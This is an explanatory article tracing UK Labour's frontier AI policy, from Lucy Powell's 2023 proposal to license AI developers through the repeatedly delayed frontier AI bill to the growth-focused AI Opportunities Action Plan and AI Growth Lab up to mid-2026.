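# UK Labour's AI policy from Lucy Powell's 2023 licensing proposal to its record in government

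## What did Lucy Powell propose in June 2023?

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow digital secretary, proposed that companies should need a licence to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now usually called frontier AI. Labour was then the main opposition to Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in the United Kingdom, and Powell was its spokesperson on technology. Under this kind of licensing, a company needs a regulator's permission before it starts, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. Britain had no such rule for AI developers at the time. Labour won power in July 2024 on a promise of a narrower law but had not introduced one by early December 2026.

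### The policy Powell was attacking

The government had presented its own plan to Parliament about ten weeks earlier, on 29 March. The white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), left AI to the sectoral regulators, the existing bodies that oversee fields such as medicines, finance and data protection. They were to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to add a statutory duty (an obligation in an Act of Parliament) later, but only if monitoring showed a need for it. The duty would have required the regulators to have regard to the principles, but would have placed no new obligations on AI companies.

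Ministers' reasons were that early legislation would burden business and that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on its use. For example, a chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

This reasoning works less well for foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and other companies then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the best-known example. The government admitted in the white paper that foundation models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. It still thought specific action "premature", and went no further than suggesting a possible legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

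On 3 May, as LBC reported in *MPs raise concerns about AI 'explosion'* (2023), MPs of both main parties pressed ministers on AI, and the Conservative Tim Loughton compared its moral dilemmas to those of advances in medical technology. Later that month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that powerful models should need a government licence. Sunak then met the heads of the leading AI companies, and their joint statement, quoted by Fox News, listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. On the day Powell's proposal came out, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak who would later write Labour's growth plan for AI, warned that within two years AI could have the power to "kill many humans".

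### The proposal itself

Powell proposed licensing AI developers in an interview with the Guardian in the first week of June 2023. According to Fox News, her main worry was that nothing regulated large language models themselves, "how they are built, how they are managed or how they are controlled". She wanted AI to follow the example of medicines and nuclear power, with developers required "to have a license in order to build these models". Powell preferred this to banning particular technologies, as the European Union was doing with facial recognition, and called for "an active, interventionist government approach". The journalist Isabel Hardman, in *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, added that a public body operating at arm's length from ministers might run the scheme.

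The proposal to license the building of AI models shifted Powell's emphasis from how people use AI to how it is developed. In *Labour's ambition for a new settlement for the digital age* (2022), she had written about technology monopolies and opaque algorithms. In the spring 2023 Commons debate on the government's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, she asked for a government "setting the rules of the game" and dwelt on employers who let algorithms assign work, rate staff and trigger dismissals.

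### How Britain licenses medicines and reactors

Powell named the two regimes together, but they control different things at different moments.

The decisive permission for a medicine comes before sale. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in Britain needs approval for the clinical trial from the medicines regulator, the MHRA (2023), which also inspects trials, laboratories and factories. The company then submits its data on safety, quality and effectiveness, and the MHRA decides whether to grant a licence. The licence is for a specific condition and group of patients, and the manufacturer has to show that the drug works well enough and is safe enough for them, as NICE explains in *Licensing medicines*. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, selling an unauthorised medicine is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, with some exceptions, including supply to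 clinical trials. After launch, the MHRA collects reports of side effects, and the company must apply to it for a variation before changing how the drug is made or how doctors are to use it.

A nuclear operator needs its licence much earlier. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) is the current guide to a regime that goes back to the 1960s. A company must hold a site licence before it installs a reactor, which in practice means before it pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety. The regulator examines the applicant as closely as the reactor. It checks whether the organisation has the competence, money and management to run the site, and whether the site is suitable.

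A licensed operator still needs the regulator's permission to proceed past "hold points", typically at the first structural concrete, at commissioning (including the arrival of fuel) and at first criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself. At each one the operator submits a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the next step is safe. The licence also has 36 standard conditions that apply throughout the life of the site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear site licensing* lists staff training, emergencies, modifications, maintenance and decommissioning among their subjects. Most of the conditions set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. The regulator can change them at any time, and it recovers its costs from applicants and licence holders. Operators are also strictly liable for nuclear damage and must have insurance or other funds to cover claims.

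### What each would mean for an AI company

Powell did not explain the comparison in detail in the remarks these outlets reported, but the rules indicate roughly what each version would look like.

Under a medicines-style licence, a company could train any model it liked, but it would have to submit test results to a regulator before release and apply for a variation to the licence when it changed the model substantially. But the MHRA approves a drug for a specific condition, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent. A regulator could license the model separately for each use, which leads back towards the sectoral approach Powell was criticising. Or it could try to judge the model for all uses at once, which is much harder than anything the MHRA decides about a drug. Licensing models before release would also do little about dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of a trained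 but unreleased model.

Nuclear-style licensing would start before training. The company would have to show it had the staff, security and emergency plans for a large training run, and the regulator might require its approval before the run started, before the model was first used inside the company and before release. Conditions on security and incident reporting would continue for as long as the model was in use. Powell's phrase about needing a licence "to build" fits this version better.

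The nuclear comparison has its own weakness, the safety case. Reactor engineers can argue from well-understood physics, but the government noted in the white paper that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even how much they can do. A regulator in 2023 could have checked a company's security and competence, but would probably have struggled to judge the model. This is a serious objection to copying the entire nuclear regime, but perhaps not to licensing itself, since medicines regulators often approve drugs on measured results when nobody fully understands how they work.

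### What Powell left open

On the BBC radio programme World at One, Powell was frank about the gaps. "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework", Hardman quotes her as saying; Powell would instead "very, very quickly" set up a group to work with government on guard rails. At least four things remained undecided:

- **The threshold.** Powell named no level of capability or size above which a model would need a licence. Training compute, the measure floated in the white paper, was an available candidate.
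- **The regulator.** An arm's-length body could mean a new one or an existing one with new powers.
- **Penalties.** The reports give no sanction for building without a licence.
- **Models trained abroad.** OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the two precedents point in opposite directions here.

The last gap, probably the most awkward, concerns models built abroad. A nuclear site licence applies to a place in Britain. An equivalent for AI, read literally, would cover a laboratory that trained its models in London but not a model trained in California and offered in Britain. The medicines rules apply to products sold in the United Kingdom wherever they are made. A licence "to build" would therefore have needed a second rule about supply to have much effect on the companies Powell had in mind.

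### The reception

On World at One, the presenter Sarah Montague asked Powell why Labour had said so little about AI before, and whether the government was already doing what she wanted, given that Sunak was in Washington to discuss AI with President Biden. Powell answered that Sunak had come to the subject "quite late in the day". Hardman was unimpressed, and saw a wider Labour habit of promising to do things better without explaining how. That criticism is fair about the lack of detail, but it does less to weaken Powell's underlying complaint, since the government had no rule for foundation models either.

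The more substantive objections came from specialists interviewed by Tech Monitor, who disagreed with one another. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, worried about who would shape the rules. She argued that large technology companies had gained great influence over the debate and had turned it towards hypothetical future systems and away from people whom AI was already harming. She said any licensing should be independent of those companies. Altman's support for licences gives her concern some weight, because an established company can afford a licence more easily than a new rival can.

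Ryan Carrier, who runs the certification body ForHumanity, wanted licensing to extend even to "two people building an AI in their garage", with independent non-governmental organisations carrying it out. ForHumanity is such an organisation, so Carrier had an interest in the proposal. His example also weakens the analogy with nuclear reactors, because small teams don't build those at home.

Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for British IT, supported certification and a register of people who work on AI in critical settings, but disagreed with Powell about whom to regulate. He said there was "no point" in regulating large language models beyond transparency, and that the rules should apply to those who put them to use. Safety regulators usually look at a whole system rather than one component, and only someone who knows the context can test properly or keep a human in charge. This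 is the best argument against Powell's scheme, and it is close to the government's own. But it does not address a problem the government conceded in its white paper. If one faulty model underlies thousands of products, each sectoral regulator sees only its own share of them, and none has clear authority over the developer.

When Tech Monitor asked Labour how licensing would work, a spokesperson said that the party was considering several options, "not just" licensing, and that the main thing was to have legislation. The reply did not answer any of the three critics, and it already moved the party somewhat away from licensing.

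The government, meanwhile, chose to cooperate with the companies. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also promised a global summit on AI safety and pointed to £100 million for an expert taskforce. The access was a voluntary commitment, which no law enforces. Two days later the science secretary, Chloe Smith, defended the white paper's "flexible framework" in the Commons, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records.

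Yet ministers had not ruled out licensing. On 20 July, the technology minister Paul Scully repeated in a written answer what Sunak had told a committee of MPs earlier that month, that the safeguards under study "could include new measures for the reporting and licensing of large training runs" (Scully, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Six weeks after Powell's interview, both main parties were considering a form of licensing.

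### Was it Labour policy?

Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, came closest to adopting Powell's proposal on 13 June, at the same London Tech Week, when he committed to regulating AI models but was much vaguer about how. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that Britain would need "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort", that "foundation AI needs regulation" and that his plans would go beyond the government's principles. It suggested that this might include licences for developers, but its quotations from Starmer don't mention them. Computer Weekly's *London Tech Week* reported the same interview mainly as a call for a franker discussion of job losses. It quoted Starmer describing the existing rules as "piecemeal sector-by-sector regulation".

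Labour did not mention licensing in its next major speech on AI. Closing the Commons debate *Artificial Intelligence* for the opposition on 29 June, Davies-Jones (2023) summed up the white paper's approach as "hurt first, fix later" and asked ministers for their view of the case for regulating foundation models now. Scully, replying for the government, called the speech "word soup".

In July Powell gave a speech to AI industry leaders, which Tech Monitor saw in advance. She focused on whether AI would benefit those who already held wealth and power, as deindustrialisation had, or the public as a whole. She wanted AI "harnessed for the public good" and promised that Labour would ensure technology was designed with workers' safety in mind, including when employers use it for surveillance, hiring and firing. This returned to a theme from the data bill debate. Tech Monitor did not mention licences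 in its account of the speech.

By the autumn Powell had left the technology brief. Dawood wrote in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* (New Statesman, 24 November) that Labour had not set out a full position on regulation, and had not decided whether to create an independent regulator or extend the powers of an existing one, such as the data protection authority. An industry source told Dawood that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing, and warned that licensing would need a "tiered approach" to avoid disadvantaging small companies.

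This evidence suggests that licensing was a shadow minister's proposal that Labour took seriously but never adopted. Peter Kyle, who took over the technology brief in September, had by then announced a narrower plan covering reporting, safety testing and security at frontier AI developers.

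## How did the licence become a narrower bill, and why was the bill delayed?

Kyle announced his plan on 2 November 2023, as Sunak closed an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Labour would require companies building frontier AI to report to the government before training a model above a set level of capability, test the model for safety under independent oversight, and protect it with strong information security. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reports the first two requirements, and Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* adds the third. Developers would have to disclose what they were doing and submit to checks, rather than ask permission as Powell had wanted.

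Neither outlet reported a reason for dropping the licence, but two seem likely. A regulator that only receives reports does not have to decide whether a model is safe, which in 2023 it would have struggled to do. The duties also resembled those in an executive order President Biden had signed three days earlier, which required developers of the most powerful models to notify the US government of training runs and share their test results. Kyle complained that the United States and the EU were "moving ahead with real safeguards" while Sunak, who had spoken of national security risks, refused to rush. Sunak accepted at the summit that binding rules would probably be needed, but for the time being he preferred an agreement with companies and other governments on safety checks before new models came out. The two parties therefore disagreed mainly about when to legislate.

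In February 2024 Kyle presented his plan as a way to turn that agreement into law. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," he told the BBC, in an interview quoted in Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. Companies would have to release all their test data and explain what they were testing for. Kyle argued that politicians had acted too late on social media and should act sooner on AI. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer, told Computing that the plans looked laudable but needed much more work to avoid discouraging investment. Unnamed Labour sources raised the same worry a year later.

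At London Tech Week on 12 June 2024, about three weeks before the election, Kyle reassured entrepreneurs and investors that Labour did not "seek to disrupt the voluntary code", as Davies reported in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*. The law would make frontier laboratories release their safety data and hold new entrants to standards existing companies had already accepted.

### One training run under three sets of rules

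The table shows what each approach would require of a London company about to train a model more capable than any on the market. Powell left most of the details open, so the row for her proposal assumes a scheme like the one for nuclear sites, which requires permission before construction.

| | Before training | Before release | Who can stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's licence | It must get a regulator's permission | It may need a further approval | The regulator, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |
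| Kyle's duties of 2023 | It must report its plans and have strong security | It must test the model under independent oversight | Nobody, so far as Kyle's outline went, if it meets the duties |
| Voluntary commitments | It has no legal duty | It has promised to co-operate with government testing | Only the company itself |

If the tests showed that the model could help an amateur break into a power company's network, the regulator under Powell's licence could block the model's release and order its developer to stop work.

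Under the duties Kyle proposed, officials would have known about the training run in advance and would now have the results. They could press the company to hold back or warn the public, but the outline gave them no power to forbid the release. Parliament could have defined "independent oversight" to include that power, though Kyle did not say that it should.

The voluntary commitments depend on the company's cooperation throughout. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) says they provide for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the testing body Sunak set up in 2023, to test frontier systems before the public uses them. AISI might find the same danger, but only if the company gave it proper access, and it could not order the company to fix it. Leading companies have also promised to restrict development if the risks become unacceptable, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules.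 That promise goes further than Kyle's duties in one respect, since it concerns stopping and not just reporting, but no regulator can enforce it.

Kyle's version dropped the main power in Powell's proposal, which was the power to refuse a licence. It would still have been a real change from the voluntary system, because companies that had never signed the commitments, or regretted signing them, would have had to report and test like the others. The government would also have learned of a dangerous project before training began, while it still had time to respond.

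### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Labour's manifesto, *Change* (2024), promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024). This pledge did not mention licences or spell out Kyle's three duties. The manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. It called for "an enduring partnership with business" to deliver growth, and ministers would later have to decide how far this aim conflicted with regulating AI companies.

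Many people expected an AI bill in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws (Euronews, 2024). The King said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024), gives the names of planned bills in brackets beside the relevant promises, but there is none beside the sentence on AI. The lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found nothing about the law's content in the background briefing either. They guessed that the government, less than two weeks old, had not had time to work it out.

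Kyle, now technology secretary, gave some of the missing details on 26 July in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would apply to the small number of companies developing the most powerful models and would create no new rules for users of AI. It would put AISI on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit. Kyle also said it would support growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty" and raising business confidence. A consultation would follow "shortly".

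Four days later Baroness Jones, a junior technology minister, confirmed in the Lords that the government would consult the public before introducing legislation. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, pointed to the gap between AI investment in Britain and in the EU, and to Meta's decision to pause some AI training because of the EU's AI Act. Jones replied that Labour's law would be "highly targeted", unlike the EU's comprehensive one, and that coordination with the EU, the United States and other allies was critical to making the measures work (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

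### The first delay came before Trump's election

The consultation did not appear that summer. On 17 October the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that it would come "in due course". The delay probably arose because ministers had promised a law before deciding what should be in it. Donald Trump's victory in the American presidential election may explain later delays, but it came almost three weeks after Vallance's statement, so it cannot explain this one.

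Kyle still sounded committed to the bill when he gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He said frontier AI was so powerful that no one could go on television and justify leaving it to a voluntary code. He said the bill would put the code into law and make AISI an arm's-length body, so that no minister, himself included, could interfere with it.

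He told the MPs just as firmly, "I am not changing the voluntary code itself", and said he was repeating the point because the industry might be listening. Taken literally, this was narrower than his plan of November 2023, which included a duty to report before training. Computing had said that duty went well beyond the Bletchley agreement, in which companies promised to cooperate on testing. If the bill only enacted the existing promises, the duty might have disappeared.

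The bill's strength also depended on which promises Kyle meant by "the code", and he did not list them in his answer. A law requiring companies to cooperate with AISI's tests would have been modest, but one enforcing their promise to restrict development when risks became unacceptable could have been stronger than anything he had proposed in opposition, depending on who decided what was unacceptable.

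### Washington and the investors

By February 2025 the bill had slipped from before Christmas to the summer at the earliest, according to three Labour sources cited in City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. They connected the delay with the new Trump administration. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, his first day in office, so the British duties no longer had an American counterpart.

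Unnamed party sources disagreed about how far work on the bill had got. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* cited two who had spoken to the Guardian. One, a senior figure, said there were "no hard proposals". The other said that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both could be right if officials had drafted a text that ministers never approved. If the first source was right, though, the bill barely existed when Washington delayed it.

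Ministers did not publicly blame Trump for the delay. Vallance gave evidence to the same committee on 11 February (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). The Labour MP Jon Pearce asked him whether the repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting. Vallance replied, "There is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like, with a consultation to follow. He said AISI was carrying on as before, but did not say whether American policy had influenced the discussions.

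Later in the session, his answers came closer to what the unnamed sources had said. Asked whether Britain would diverge from the EU, he called it "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke regulation of a global technology. Rules often differ at first, he argued, but then have to converge so that companies can develop international products. This is a respectable argument for coordination, and Jones had made a similar one the previous July, when Biden was still president. It became an argument for delay only after the US, the most important partner, had turned against regulation.

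In the same week, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" of AI, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration. A government spokesperson, quoted by the Law Gazette, said Britain had declined because the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Commentators nonetheless linked the refusal to the delayed bill. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes media accounts in which both were part of an effort to stay close to Washington and avoid tariffs.

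The timing fits the American explanation for February 2025 fairly well. Kyle described a bill in some detail in December, and ten weeks later his colleague said there wasn't one. But the sources for that explanation were anonymous, and they may have preferred blaming Washington to admitting that their government had not settled its policy.

The fear of losing investment fits the record less well. In July 2024 Kyle had said that the law would help investment by ending uncertainty. In December he told MPs that a recent investment summit had brought in £63 billion of commitments, £24.3 billion of them directly related to AI. Investors made those commitments after Labour had promised the law in its manifesto and in the King's Speech, although, as the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse pointed out, pledges at a summit do not always turn into spending. A bill that wrote companies' existing promises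 into law should also have added little to their burden, though they might reasonably have worried that a later government would tighten it. There is little evidence that this bill would have driven companies away, but the fear of that could still have influenced ministers.

### Waiting for more powerful AI, and for copyright

In the spring the bill's focus shifted to more distant technology. Vallance told peers on 29 April that it would cover artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean systems that match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would exceed human ability. It would leave out anything that regulators already covered. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that ministers were holding the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected.

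Ministers had always said that the law was meant for future AI. Vallance had urged caution in February, telling MPs that over-regulation can kill a fast-moving technology, though he accepted that acting too late causes problems too. Labour had also designed its law for a handful of companies, but Vallance said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had just surprised the industry, had shown that "more than a handful" would build large language models.

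This is a good reason to set the threshold carefully, but the government could still have published a proposal. It could have consulted on where to set the threshold, and Parliament could have let ministers adjust it later through regulations. Vallance had also told the MPs that some experts expected general intelligence within a year or two. If they might be right, work on a law needed to start soon, because it still had to go through consultation and Parliament. Kyle had drawn that conclusion in December, when he cited the power of the technology as the reason to legislate.

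In June 2025 Tech Monitor, following the Guardian, reported that the government had postponed legislation by at least a year to replace the short bill with a more comprehensive one covering copyright as well as safety. The new bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources said might come in May 2026. The article attributed the plan to Kyle, but the explanation came from an unnamed government source, who said ministers could "use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright".

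The government needed a solution on AI and copyright because of a dispute over a separate data bill. It favoured letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Kate Bush campaigned against this, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for creators to the data bill. MPs who resisted the Lords' amendments backed the government's stated view that a separate legislative process should consider AI and copyright as a whole, as Pinsent Masons explains.

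Copyright explains the change of plan in June well, because ministers wanted to pass the data bill and could offer the critics another bill. It explains the earlier delays much less well. Jones had told peers as early as July 2024 that the consultation on the AI law would cover the creative industries, yet Kyle could still describe a short bill in December without mentioning them. The safety measures did not depend on copyright either, since Parliament can require a company to report a training run without deciding whether it must pay for the novels in its training data. Once ministers had joined the two, the safety measures had to wait for copyright, even though they were the least controversial part of the programme and copyright was one of the most controversial.

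### A new minister and a speech without a bill

In the summer of 2025, Vallance told peers that the government was still refining its proposals and hoped to consult "before the end of the year", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). On 21 July, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked again when the consultation would appear (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kyle had promised it "shortly" almost exactly a year earlier.

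In September Starmer moved Kyle out of the technology department and replaced him with Liz Kendall. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* noted that she would inherit neither a bill nor a consultation. It also cited YouGov polling in which 90 per cent of respondents wanted the authorities to approve frontier models before companies trained them. Such approval is close to what Powell had proposed in 2023 and well beyond anything Kyle had promised. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney wrote that she had asked for the consultation's date in a written question and received a general statement about well-designed regulation instead.

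The bill had already been delayed for more than a year when the minister changed, so the change can't have caused the delay. The delay also continued under the new minister. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that on 17 November a minister told peers, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", and declined to speculate about future sessions of Parliament.

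The next session opened with a King's Speech on 13 May 2026, the month the sources had suggested, but the King did not mention AI. *The King's Speech 2026* (UK government, 2026) included bills on cyber security and digital identity, and a Regulating for Growth Bill to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, called AI's omission conspicuous after so many commitments. There was no copyright bill either, so adding copyright had delayed the safety measures for another year without producing a law on either subject.

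## What did the AI Opportunities Action Plan put in place of new rules?

While the frontier AI bill stalled, the government pursued a programme for growth. Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who had advised Sunak, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Kyle presented it to the UK Parliament in January 2025. Ministers announced that they would take forward all 50 of its recommendations, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). But in their formal response to Parliament on the same day, 13 January, they agreed with 47 and partially agreed with two, on a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and on visas for graduates of top foreign universities. On the remaining one, about copyright law, they said only that they had launched a consultation.

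Most of the plan concerns computers, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Its best-known target is to expand the AI Research Resource, the supercomputers that the state lets researchers and young companies use for free, at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford expected each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing power by then, so the cost would rise far less than twentyfold. He also assumed that demand would quadruple every year, so a twentyfold increase would meet little more than two years of growth.

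AI Growth Zones are areas where companies building data centres get faster planning approval and better access to electricity. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. Its data centre would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. A National Data Library would open public-sector data to researchers and companies, beginning with at least five valuable data sets.

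### The recommendations on regulation

Clifford described Britain's existing approach to regulation as a strength to preserve. Eight of his recommendations dealt with regulation, safety and assurance (checks that an AI system works as its maker claims).

| Clifford's recommendation | The government's response |
|---|---|
| Keep supporting and expanding AISI | Agreed. It would fund AISI through spending reviews, make it a statutory body and consult on a law for the most powerful models |
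| Make the rules on mining text and data at least as competitive as the EU's | It had launched a consultation |
| Fund regulators to build up their AI expertise | Agreed. Departments would first ask their regulators what they needed |
| Use official guidance to steer regulators towards safe AI innovation | Agreed, where there was a problem and the law allowed such guidance |
| Set up sandboxes, schemes for testing products under supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules | Agreed. It would pick priority sectors |
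| Require all regulators to report yearly on how they have enabled AI innovation | Agreed, but it would "request" reports, and only from regulators with significant AI work |
| Invest in assurance tools | Agreed. It would seek more money for AISI's research grants |
| Consider the future role of the Alan Turing Institute | Agreed. It would work with the institute |

None of these placed an obligation on companies building frontier AI. The new tasks fell to departments and regulators. Clifford wanted regulators to support AI innovation as part of their existing statutory duty to promote economic growth, known as the Growth Duty. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *What is the impact of the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan” on UK AI regulation?*, concluded that regulators' focus had changed from regulating AI to promoting it. That slightly overstates the change, since regulators kept all their powers,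 but the yearly reports would mainly show how well they were promoting AI. Clifford suggested measuring how quickly regulators published guidance and decided on licences, and how much they spent on AI work, but not how many harms they prevented.

If regulators still did too little for innovation, Clifford wanted the government to consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could issue trial licences that overrode a sector's rules, and accept liability for the risks. Such a licence would be almost the reverse of Powell's, since it would let a company do something a regulator's rules forbade.

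Yet Clifford wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to make clear how Britain would regulate frontier models. He did not argue against a law, but asked that any regulation preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built up. In reply, ministers promised the consultation for spring 2025 and said that the law would "help kickstart growth" by giving companies certainty. The bill was therefore officially part of the growth programme, which replaced it only in practice, because ministers carried out much of the rest of the programme but never published the consultation.

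### The growth argument and its figures

Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, praised the Conservatives for founding AISI but said that government "shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He argued that some countries would make breakthroughs while others would have to buy them, and that investors were already choosing where to go. He wanted Britain to be the "best state partner" for frontier companies anywhere in the world. He promised to "test and understand AI before we regulate it", so that any rules would be proportionate and scientific. Kyle said in the press release that Britain had for too long been "curious and often cautious bystanders".

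Clifford made the case most carefully. He argued that if AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from better computers and skills, and that if it continued, a country with no stake in the technology would leave the important decisions to others. This is a strong argument for investing, but it has little bearing on regulation, because a country can build data centres and also require a few companies to report their test results.

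Starmer promised to test AI before regulating it, but AISI could test models only if the companies cooperated. He also did not say how much the government would need to understand before it acted.

The UK government said that if Britain fully embraced AI, productivity could grow by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. It credited the first figure to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). That figure was the top of the IMF's April 2024 forecast range, which Bloomberg Law's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) reports as 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year.

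IMF staff have since estimated a much smaller gain of 1.4 per cent in total after ten years (Bellon, Deb and colleagues 2026, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*). Growth of 1.5 per cent a year would add up to about 16 per cent over the same period. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Bellon and colleagues leave out the contribution of extra investment in equipment. They call their model conservative, and its assumption about cost savings comes from experiments published in 2023, when AI was far weaker than it is now. Other studies they cite range from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade. The £47 billion is therefore a possible outcome near the optimistic end of one forecast, and a weak basis for deciding how much Britain should regulate AI.

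### Paris and a new name for AISI

Two decisions in February 2025 suggested that the government's priorities were changing. One was its refusal, alongside the United States, to sign the Paris declaration on 11 February. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments that had backed the declaration, including China's. The UK government said the text was too vague and too weak on security, which was nearly the opposite of Vance's objection. Downing Street denied following Washington, and BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US."

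Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government said it agreed with much of the text. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing. The defence think tank RUSI was more charitable, suggesting in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that Britain might be defending the safety agenda it had begun at Bletchley.

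Ministers kept to their explanation that the declaration was too weak on security. Twycross (2025), a junior minister, repeated it almost word for word in a letter to a peer that July. The explanation would be more convincing if the government had brought forward its own frontier AI bill.

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for growth. eWeek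 quoted the press release as saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle presented the change as part of the growth programme, saying it would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*). But he also told MPs that none of the promised prosperity was possible without mitigating AI's risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

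AISI's work probably changed less than its name. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models and employed more than 100 researchers. It still studied some wider social effects, including how well AI can persuade people. Ministers had promised in January 2025 to put it on a statutory footing but had not done so, so its access to models still depended on the companies.

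### Kendall and the AI Growth Lab

As technology secretary, Kendall kept the emphasis on growth and took the idea of relaxing rules further with the AI Growth Lab, a planned set of sandboxes in many sectors. In each, the government would suspend or adjust particular regulations for a limited time so that companies could test AI products under supervision. The first would cover healthcare, professional services, transport and factory robots, according to the UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*.

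Kendall (2026) said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* on 8 June that ministers would legislate for the lab in the Regulating for Growth Bill. That year's King's Speech included no frontier AI bill, so the government planned to ask Parliament for power to relax rules on AI products before it had asked for any power over the companies building the most capable models.

Kendall's main aim was for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and she announced more than £200 million towards it. She rejected calls to pause AI, arguing that others would then exploit the technology for their own interests. The next day, *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* praised Britain's "pragmatic, not dogmatic" regulation and set out £1.1 billion of support for AI hardware and £500 million for investment in British AI companies. She spoke of risks to national security, jobs and democracy,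 and said some AI capabilities were doubling every four months. Neither speech, as published, mentioned a law for frontier developers.

Her argument against a pause is reasonable, since Britain could not stop AI development elsewhere, but it does not apply to the bill Labour had promised, which would not have paused any development.

### What the plan has delivered

By 29 January 2026, ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions, according to the government's progress report. They had designated five Growth Zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. They had also opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and committed £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion of computing capacity. The National Data Library had more than £100 million in funding and had begun asking researchers and companies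 which data they wanted.

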